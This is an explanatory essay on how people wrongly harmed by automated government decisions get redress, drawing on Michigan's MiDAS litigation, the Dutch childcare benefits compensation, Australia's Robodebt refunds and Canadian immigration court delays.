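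Bauserman sued for damages on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that the agency had taken their property without a fair hearing. His case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court ruled that people had six months to file from when the agency first took their money, so only those who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015 could join the case, though MiDAS had been producing fraud findings since 2013.

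The second ruling helped the people who remained. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Michigan's ordinary benefit appeals were inadequate because they could correct a benefits decision but could not compensate someone for losing property without a hearing. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have applied an older test used by Michigan's lower courts, and concluded that it did not support damages in this case.

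The state settled for $20 million three months later. According to Bridge Michigan, more than 3,000 people were in line for a share, an average of less than $6,700 before any legal fees. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge who approved the settlement in January 2024 called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent. But the state had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Some of those left out had never paid anything, and some had lost their money too early to join the case. The state's own review had no such cut-off, so it could reverse findings and refund money for people who were too late to sue.

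### What the Dutch officials did

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare costs and could reclaim them later. It used a risk model to score applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials checked the high-scoring ones. Officials also investigated groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without needing a score. In both cases, they demanded documents, stopped payments and reclaimed money. They often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

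The compensation rules focus on how officials behaved. One ground for compensation is that the authority was biased against a particular parent. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a ministerial letter to parliament, lists five signs of this: officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, conducted a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. None of these requires the parent to show how the risk model worked, or even that it scored the parent.

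### Thirty thousand euros first

Parents had to apply for compensation by the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did. A special government unit, the UHT, gave each application a quick first test. Parents who passed got at least €30,000 before anyone examined their losses in detail. The UHT then carried out a full assessment, which could increase the payment but not reduce it below €30,000.

By the end of 2025 the UHT had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. The first test had missed 14,805 of them, about a third, who had to wait for the full assessment. A quick test is a good way to pay people early, but on these figures it would have been a bad way to make final refusals.

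About 60% of the recognised parents got exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. When a member of parliament asked how often the payment had exceeded the parent's actual loss, the government gave only the amounts it had paid. The flat sum avoids calculating the actual loss of most parents, so it can overcompensate someone who lost €3,000. But it also spares parents from reconstructing years of family finances for the authority that had accused them.

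The full assessments were mostly finished by the end of 2025. By then the whole scheme had cost about €6.9 billion, of which just over €1.7 billion was for the flat payments and full assessments. The rest includes administration and other help, such as paying off parents' private debts.

### The queue for further losses

Parents who lost more than the standard compensation covers, such as a home or a business, can make a further claim. An independent committee, the CWS, used to assess these claims one by one. The minister estimated that the committee would have needed another 10 to 20 years to clear its queue.

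The government has been moving parents to two faster routes. One runs through a foundation called SGH. The other, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), offers fixed amounts for different kinds of harm. Parents who had not chosen by September 1, 2026 were to go to MijnHerstel by default but could switch. A parent whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can still ask for an individual calculation, but must then provide evidence of the losses and their connection to the scandal.

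Parents had made more than 20,000 of these further claims by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. It aims to settle them all by the end of 2027. Only about 3,300 parents had completed the process by March 2026, so the government would need to settle more than 1,000 claims a month to meet that target. MijnHerstel had produced about 75 signed agreements in its first six months.

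Court deadlines have not solved the problem. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the UHT 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%). It had to pay penalties for missing them, but in June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive. A penalty can make an agency deal with one file sooner, but if the agency lacks the capacity to handle thousands of files on time, the penalty mainly compensates the parent for waiting.

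Independent review has also been slow. An advisory committee considers parents' objections and takes 21 weeks on average, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, with a possible extension of six. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were open. The committee gives parents some protection, since the UHT usually follows its advice. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the UHT departed from that advice to a parent's disadvantage in 24 cases.

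### Did 20,000 parents get money by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the tax authority had stopped because they supposedly ignored its letters. When the UHT assessed these parents, the government could not show that it had sent the letters, and this could count as evidence that officials had treated them unfairly. However, the tax authority does have some records of what it sent.

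If NRC is right, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million (20,000 × €30,000) and would have gone to almost half of all the recognised parents. The minister, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. The records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether the parent replied, and a parent could have suffered unfair treatment in several other ways. She said the only way to find out would be to repeat every full assessment, including the interview with the parent. She refused because this would be impractical and would frighten parents whom the government had promised they could keep their money.

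She has good reason to keep that promise, because people who had already lost money to one official reassessment should not have to fear another. But the government could estimate the number of mistakes without reopening everyone's case. It could invite a random sample of a few hundred parents to be reassessed and guarantee that they would keep their compensation whatever the result. Without something like this, nobody knows whether NRC's figure is roughly right or far too high.

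### Four ways to undo the damage

| | Australia's refunds, 2020 | Australia's second settlement | Michigan's review | The Dutch scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first? | The government | The person, by registering | The agency | The parent, by applying |
| When does the money come? | Without an individual review | After sorting into categories, or after a full assessment | After an individual review | €30,000 after a quick test, more after a full assessment |
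| How much? | What the government had collected | $1,750, $1,000 or assessed losses | What the agency had wrongly collected | At least €30,000, plus proven further losses |
| Who decides? | The government | A law firm under court supervision | The agency that made the findings | A special government unit, with outside advisers |
| How long? | 94% of the money in under four months | About two years from approval | More than 62,000 cases by August 2017, two years after automation stopped | Years, with further claims still open in mid-2026 |

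An agency that already has a list of the people it harmed should not make them apply for review or repayment. Australia's refunds and Michigan's review both started from such lists. The Dutch government could have opened the files of all parents with large debts without waiting for a form, though it could not have paid them all automatically, because some of the reclaimed benefits lawfully belonged to the state.

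Who decides matters less for refunds than for compensation for further losses. An agency can repay a sum in its own accounts about as well as anyone else, if someone checks the list of refunds. Deciding whether a wrongful debt ended someone's marriage or ruined their business takes more judgment, and the agency has an obvious interest in finding that it did not. The Dutch experience shows that an independent body also needs enough staff, because a fair assessment is of limited use to a parent who has to wait 15 years for it.

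### When to cancel the whole class

Cancelling every debt in a class gives up some money that people really owe. Checking every debt costs staff time. On those two costs alone, cancelling is cheaper when

(share of people who really owe) × (average debt) < (cost of checking one case)

Australia had collected an average of about $2,000 from each person. Administering the second settlement costs $490 for each registered person. If a check cost the same, cancelling the debts would be cheaper than checking them as long as fewer than about one in four people really owed the money. Checking payslips should cost less than assessing a psychiatric injury, and at $200 a check the threshold would be one in ten.

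The formula leaves out several things that favour cancelling. People wait for their money while officials work through the files, and the officials will wrongly confirm some debts. A mistaken refund at least goes to someone who was recently on a low income, while nobody gets back the hours spent on checking. If the agency has no valid evidence for any debt in the class, as with averaging, it should not keep the money while it looks for evidence.

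Michigan could have combined the two methods. Its staff checked 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made alone and upheld only about 6,000. The state could have cancelled all 40,195 at once and concentrated on the 22,589 that investigators had handled, more than half of which it upheld. Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not cheated, so the state could have dropped the fraud accusations and dealt with any overpayments separately.

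Cancellation works less well for refusals, because a new applicant like Ms Tolley would still need a decision on her claim.

The cost of including people who were not owed anything also depends on what they get. A refund cannot exceed what the person paid, which limited the cost of Australia's mistakes in 2020. The Dutch flat payment has no such limit, so a parent who lost nothing could receive €30,000. A government that wants to be quick and generous should therefore refund the whole class automatically but check more carefully before paying large fixed sums on top. If it still believes that a particular person owes money, it can recalculate the debt from proper evidence within a fixed period and let the person respond before collecting anything.

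## What a new decision leaves unrepaired

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands repaid large groups of people at once. Someone who challenges a single refusal and wins usually gets less. Suppose Ms Tolley's benefit is $800 a month and an official awards it 20 months late. If the award is backdated, she receives $16,000 in arrears. But she has paid $1,400 in interest on money she borrowed for rent, and lost the flat anyway. The arrears cover only the benefit she was already owed, so they don't compensate her for the interest or the loss of the flat. The agency may also still be wrongly matching other claimants to cars they don't own.

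### Waiting for the Federal Court

Delay causes many of these losses, and in Canada it is getting worse. People started about 6,400 immigration cases in the Federal Court in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025. CityNews' *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court* (2026) reports more than 27,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Global News' *Federal Court staff working weekends, vacations to keep up with cases* reports that the court had 28,000 immigration cases pending in the summer, or more than 600 for each of its 44 judges.

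| Stage | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The registry processes a new filing | 48 hours (target) | Up to eight weeks |
| The applicant files the full written case | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
| A judge decides whether to allow a hearing | One to three months | Six to 12 months |
| The whole case | 14 to 18 months in 2024 | Upwards of two years |

*Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines* (Khan, 2026) describes the court notice that is the source for the registry's delay and the longer deadline. The Ottawa lawyer Cédric Marin estimated the wait for permission for CTV News, and the two-year figure comes from another Ottawa lawyer, Jacqueline Bonisteel.

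*Federal Court offers bar, litigants expedited 'no-hearing' judicial review* (Schmitz, 2024) gives the 2024 figure and describes a faster procedure for study permits. If both sides agree, a judge decides permission and the case together, on the papers alone, within five months. Giving up a hearing for a faster decision seems worthwhile for an applicant who argues only that the reasons didn't take account of the file.

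The federal budget gives the courts only $58 million more over four years from 2027–28, or $14.5 million a year. That is about 8% of the spending planned in the Courts Administration Service's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026), and the service has to divide it among four courts and several purposes, including translation and buildings.

### Has automation caused the surge?

Bonisteel told Global News that officers spend less time on each file because of automation, and that refusals now show no sign that anyone engaged with the evidence. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Fatemah Mehrara, said the immigration department, IRCC, closed its informal channels as it introduced the new tools. Lawyers used to contact a visa office manager, who would reopen the file if there had been a mistake. She told CityNews that applicants now turn to the court.

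IRCC says, as it did in Kémy Adé's case, that officers make the decisions. It attributes the litigation to several causes, including record numbers of decisions and more applications than places for immigrants.

Moving2Canada (2026) found some support for the department in court statistics. Judges allowed roughly 9% to 12% of immigration cases to proceed in both 2020 and 2025, and one might expect that share to rise if refusals had become much worse. But the total number of cases was much larger in 2025, so judges saw an arguable case about four times as often. The share is also weak evidence about cases that the government settled before a judge looked at them.

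IRCC's figures for study permits do not fit its explanation well. Demand for new permits fell by 44% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025, while the refusal rate rose from 49% to 59%, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. At those rates, every 100 applications and 49 refusals in the earlier period would have become 56 applications and about 33 refusals a year later. Yet the court reported growth in cases about study, work and travel permits. However, a higher refusal rate can come from stricter policy, and some of the new cases complain that IRCC has not decided at all.

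Courts outside Canada are also under pressure. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (2026) reports that its migration cases have more than doubled since 2022–23, but it does not mention automation. Software may well have caused some of Canada's extra cases, but the published figures cannot show how many.

### What runs out in the meantime

Martha Lozada Gomez, a Colombian, applied in 2014 to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. An officer refused her in July 2016. In November 2017 the government admitted that the procedure had been unfair and agreed that a different officer would decide again, but nobody did. She lived on temporary permits until 2023, when IRCC refused to renew them. Her lawyers then asked what had happened to the new decision. The government answered that it owed her none because her lawyers had never filed a form withdrawing her lawsuit, although they had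 withdrawn it orally in front of the judge and the government's lawyer.

The government scheduled her removal for January 18, 2024, and a judge halted it that day. In October 2025, more than nine years after the refusal, Justice Brouwer of the Federal Court called the government's behaviour "egregious" and ordered the new decision. Brouwer also wrote that he expected IRCC to decide before anyone took steps to remove her, but he left that expectation out of the formal judgment.

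He thought her lawyers were partly to blame for the delay because they had not followed up for years. Anyone who settles should get written confirmation that the agency has reopened the file, and set a date to check on it.

An applicant may also lose a place before the new decision is made. A student's college offer may expire, and an immigrant who wins a new decision may find that the year's places have been filled, because the order does not add places to the government's immigration plan. IRCC had 249,555 economic immigration applications on hand in June 2026, and CIC News (2026) reports that 23% of them, about 57,000, were waiting because the plan had no room.

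Other losses never appear in a court file. University of Toronto researchers studied online posts by visa applicants and found that delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, Jagannathan reports. IRCC's own assessment of its sorting tool rates such effects as reversible and moderate at most. The department can still issue a delayed visa, but doing so does not reverse the effect of a missed wedding.

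Judges can prevent some of these losses if the applicant asks early. They can halt a removal, restore a benefit, or set a deadline that falls before an offer expires. They can do less about time that has already passed. In July 2026 the Federal Court ordered IRCC to decide a study permit application that had waited about three and a half years, although the service standard was 60 days (Khan, 2026, *Court orders writ of mandamus, finds 3.5-year study permit delay unjustified*).

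### Cases that end without a ruling

Delay can also end the lawsuit. A court may dismiss a case as moot if the course has finished, the applicant has left or the agency has corrected the individual file, as New Zealand's justice ministry did for Allan Yorston. Judges in most common-law countries can still decide a moot case if the question is important and likely to come up again, but they don't have to. An applicant who wants a ruling on the software should therefore show that it is still making the same error in other people's cases.

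Settlement is often better for the applicant than a ruling, because it is quicker and can deliver something a judge would not order. In 2019 the Canadian government let at least 70 people apply to sponsor their parents or grandparents in return for dropping two lawsuits over how it had allocated places. CIC News' *IRCC ‘quietly’ settled Parents and Grandparents Program lawsuits, CBC reports* (2019) says the deal was secret and included a non-disclosure agreement. People who had lost out in the same way but had not sued got neither a place nor a judgment they could use.

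A settlement may also provide only for another decision. Schmitz reports that the young Iranian musician discussed earlier had dropped a previous lawsuit when IRCC agreed to reconsider her case, and that an officer then refused her again.

### Lawful second refusals

An agency can refuse someone a second time without disobeying the order to decide again. Justice Brouwer accepted that IRCC could turn down Lozada Gomez again after reasonably assessing the facts and the law, but it could not decline to make the decision. An agency may also rely on a ground it did not consider the first time, such as the wages of Ms Tolley's brother.

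New facts can justify a second refusal even on a point the applicant has already won. In the 1990s a Canadian visa officer refused a man for belonging to a criminal organisation, and the immigration appeal tribunal allowed his appeal on humanitarian grounds. A second officer refused him under the same provision, using information the tribunal had not seen. The courts held that the statute permitted this.

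The law may also have changed by the time a new decision is made. Canada tried three times to have Mr Al Yamani, a Palestinian with permanent residence, declared inadmissible because of his alleged links to a militant group. The first attempt failed because it infringed his freedom of association, and the second because the decision-maker had not properly analysed the word "subversion". Parliament had meanwhile amended the statute, and the government began a third inquiry under the new wording. In the Federal Court's *Al Yamani v. Canada* (2003), he argued that the earlier rulings had settled the matter. The judge was troubled by the length and number of the proceedings but attributed them to Mr Al Yamani's effective use of his legal remedies, and rejected his claim that another inquiry was an abuse of process.

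That reasoning is harsh on someone who used those remedies successfully. Under it, delay also does harm beyond the wait itself, because each extra year gives the legislature more time to change the rules. Canada's border security law of March 2026 denies a full refugee hearing to people who claimed more than a year after first arriving, and it applies retroactively to claims made from June 3, 2025. Whether such a change applies to a returned case depends on how the legislature wrote it.

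### When the agency repeats itself

Andrew Koltun, an Ontario lawyer, told Global News about an unlawful second refusal. His client, an Afghan refugee, won in court because an officer had not reviewed all the evidence. The next decision copied the first one's reasons and made the same error. The client went back to court and still had no hearing date more than a year and a half later.

A judge may eventually order a particular outcome instead of sending the case back again. Yves LeBon, a Canadian in a low-security American jail, had asked to serve his sentence in Canada. The public safety minister refused, and a court set the refusal aside because the minister had not weighed the factors in the statute. The minister refused again. A second judge found that he had paid only "lip service" to the first ruling and ordered him to accept the transfer within 45 days.

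The minister appealed, arguing that he was entitled to a third attempt. The Federal Court of Appeal (2013) disagreed for two reasons. First, the evidence did not support the only factor against the transfer, so approval was the only lawful decision left. Second, the minister had shown a "closed mind", and another attempt would cause more delay and harm. The second reason might help an applicant whose entitlement is less certain, though the judges tied it to the unusual circumstances of the case. LeBon had waited more than four years by then, including the weeks when the appeal court suspended the order he had won.

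In the United States, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result in *Baez-Sanchez v. Barr* (2020). An immigration judge had waived the rule that kept Jorge Baez-Sanchez, a Mexican with a criminal conviction, from seeking a visa for crime victims. The Board of Immigration Appeals decided that she had no power to do so. The court rejected the Board's reasoning and sent the case back with specific questions, but the Board ignored them and wrote that the court was wrong. The court then refused to send the case back again and left the waiver in force. This was easier than in LeBon's case because an official had already ruled in the applicant's favour. Baez-Sanchez still had to apply for the visa.

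Repeated refusals do not guarantee that a court will make the decision itself. The government had already had to set aside two refusals of Ifeanyi Aniekwe's application to study at Mohawk College in Ontario when an officer refused him a third time. According to the summary in the Federal Courts Reports, the judge would not order a permit because the dispute was about facts. She instead ordered a fast decision, in time for the college's deadline, and made the government pay costs.

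Canadian judges award costs in immigration cases only for "special reasons". An unreasonable decision is not enough, even if it delays the applicant, as the Federal Court told Mr Shaikh when it set aside the decision to refuse him. Aniekwe got costs because of repeated refusals, delay and the government's unexplained rejection of his offers to settle. Lozada Gomez got $10,000, less than half of the $21,263 she calculated as her legal costs. Justice Brouwer meant the award to denounce the government's conduct, but a department can easily afford $10,000.

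Contempt of court is more serious and much rarer. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the Home Secretary in contempt for disobeying a judge's order to bring back an asylum seeker whom his department had removed to Zaire. In 2025 the judge in Idaho's Medicaid case held the state's health department in contempt. The judges in Baez-Sanchez's case said the Board was lucky he had not asked them to hold it in contempt.

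Contempt proceedings work better against an agency that refuses to act than against one that acts badly. An official who decides again with poor reasons has usually complied with a bare order to reconsider, so the applicant has to start a new challenge. This is another reason to ask the court for specific directions, or at least for a warning, like the one in Paul Armatowicz's case, that it may decide the matter itself next time.

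### Compensation

None of these orders would compensate Ms Tolley for her interest or her lost flat. In England, and generally in other common-law countries, she could not get damages just because the decision was unlawful. She would also have to prove a recognised civil wrong, such as negligence or misfeasance in public office. Negligence claims often fail because judges are reluctant to find that officials who apply a statute owe each applicant a separate duty of care. The US Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue federal agencies only for relief "other than money damages". It sometimes allows a court to order an agency to pay a benefit, but not to compensate someone for an eviction.

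For misfeasance, the Supreme Court of Canada requires "a conscious disregard for the interests of those who will be affected", a passage Lozada Gomez's side cited to the Federal Court. A program has no state of mind, and the officials who bought it may honestly have believed that it worked. The claim is more realistic if they kept using it after someone warned them, as documents suggest happened with Robodebt. In some places, such as Michigan after the Bauserman ruling, people can also bring constitutional claims.

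French administrative courts start from nearly the opposite position. Since 1973 they have treated an unlawful decision as a fault for which the authority may have to pay compensation. The applicant must still prove a direct loss, and normally gets nothing if the authority could lawfully have made the same decision. If the brother's wages really did disqualify Ms Tolley, she would probably lose this claim too.

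Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by a breach of the regulation, including a breach by a public body. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in May 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, which had used software to guess people's political leanings. The court held that a person must show that the breach caused them damage, but that national courts may not reject a claim because the damage was too slight.

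In Europe, Ms Tolley could argue that the agency breached its duty to keep accurate data by recording someone else's car as hers. She would then have to connect that error to the interest and the flat. Article 82 would not help her if the data were correct and the agency had merely misread the benefit rules.

A separate EU doctrine, state liability, requires governments to compensate people for some breaches of EU law. The rule the government broke must give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. This could help someone if software wrongly denied them a right of residence under EU law, but it would rarely help with a benefit that exists only under national law.

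Agencies can also pay without a lawsuit. Australia has a discretionary scheme under which a federal agency may compensate people who lost money through its defective administration, even though it has no legal duty to. For a loss like Ms Tolley's $1,400, this is far more practical than suing. The scheme's weakness is that the agency decides whether its own administration was defective.

### Reaching the software

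Even a clear ruling may change nothing for the next applicant. The judges told the Board that it had to obey their ruling in Baez-Sanchez's case but could keep arguing in other cases that the ruling was wrong (full opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The BIA Is Behaving Badly (and Judge Easterbrook Is Not Amused)*). In a dispute over a faulty program, the judge usually has one person's file and no evidence of how the program treated everyone else. An official can remove the car from Ms Tolley's claim without telling the staff who maintain the matching rule.

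Class actions avoid this problem, as the one over America's humanities grants did, but they can be slow. A group of Canadian cases about self-employed immigrants who were refused had been before the Federal Court for nearly 30 months when the court predicted hearings from 2027, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court warns permanent residency applicants not to disobey orders further*. Judges may instead choose a few lead cases, as the Federal Court is doing with more than 2,000 constitutional challenges to the border security law.

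Ombudsmen and auditors can examine a system without waiting for anyone to sue. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 900 jobseekers. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling, but the government had not updated its automated process. An individual appeal was unlikely to reveal that pattern. However, an ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy, and the Brazilian audits of automated pension refusals also depend on the agency to act.

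A regulator may be able to ban a program, as Austria's data protection authority did with the jobseeker program AMAS. The ban protected every jobseeker at once. But a court later found the program lawful, which meant the employment service had gone without it for years because of a legal error.

Agencies sometimes suspend a system themselves. The Home Office stopped using its visa streaming tool in August 2020, after a migrants' charity challenged it in court but before any judge ruled. The Australian government also paused the cancellations before the ombudsman reported. A suspension protects future applicants quickly, but it does not reopen past refusals unless the agency also agrees to do so.

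### What wider remedies would cost

Agencies have good reasons to resist some of this. If the number of immigration places is fixed, giving one to someone who won in court means that one of the 57,000 people on the waiting list does not get a place. A court deadline can similarly push other people back in a queue. Suspending a whole system also delays people it would have approved, as the Arkansas backlog showed.

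Courts are poorly equipped to run automated decision systems, as the judge in Idaho's Medicaid case acknowledged. An ombudsman or auditor with technical staff is better placed to find the fault, leaving the court to enforce the correction if the agency refuses to make it.

The argument about money is weaker than it looks, because the losses exist whether or not the agency pays for them. Winnipeg lawyer Nalini Reddy told Global News that her perception is that IRCC's technology has saved nothing overall and has only moved the work to the courts, though she gave no calculation. Applicants certainly bear costs that do not appear in the department's accounts.

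Suppose a legislature required an agency to pay $100 for each month that a wrongful refusal had kept someone waiting. Ms Tolley would get $2,000 for her 20 months. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful refusals, only 30 people got the benefit by going to court. If they had all waited as long as she did, the agency would owe them $60,000 in total, or $60 for each wrongful refusal. The agency could afford that and would have little reason to repair the software. If it had to find and pay all 1,000 people for the same wait, it would owe $2 million, and repairing the software might be cheaper.
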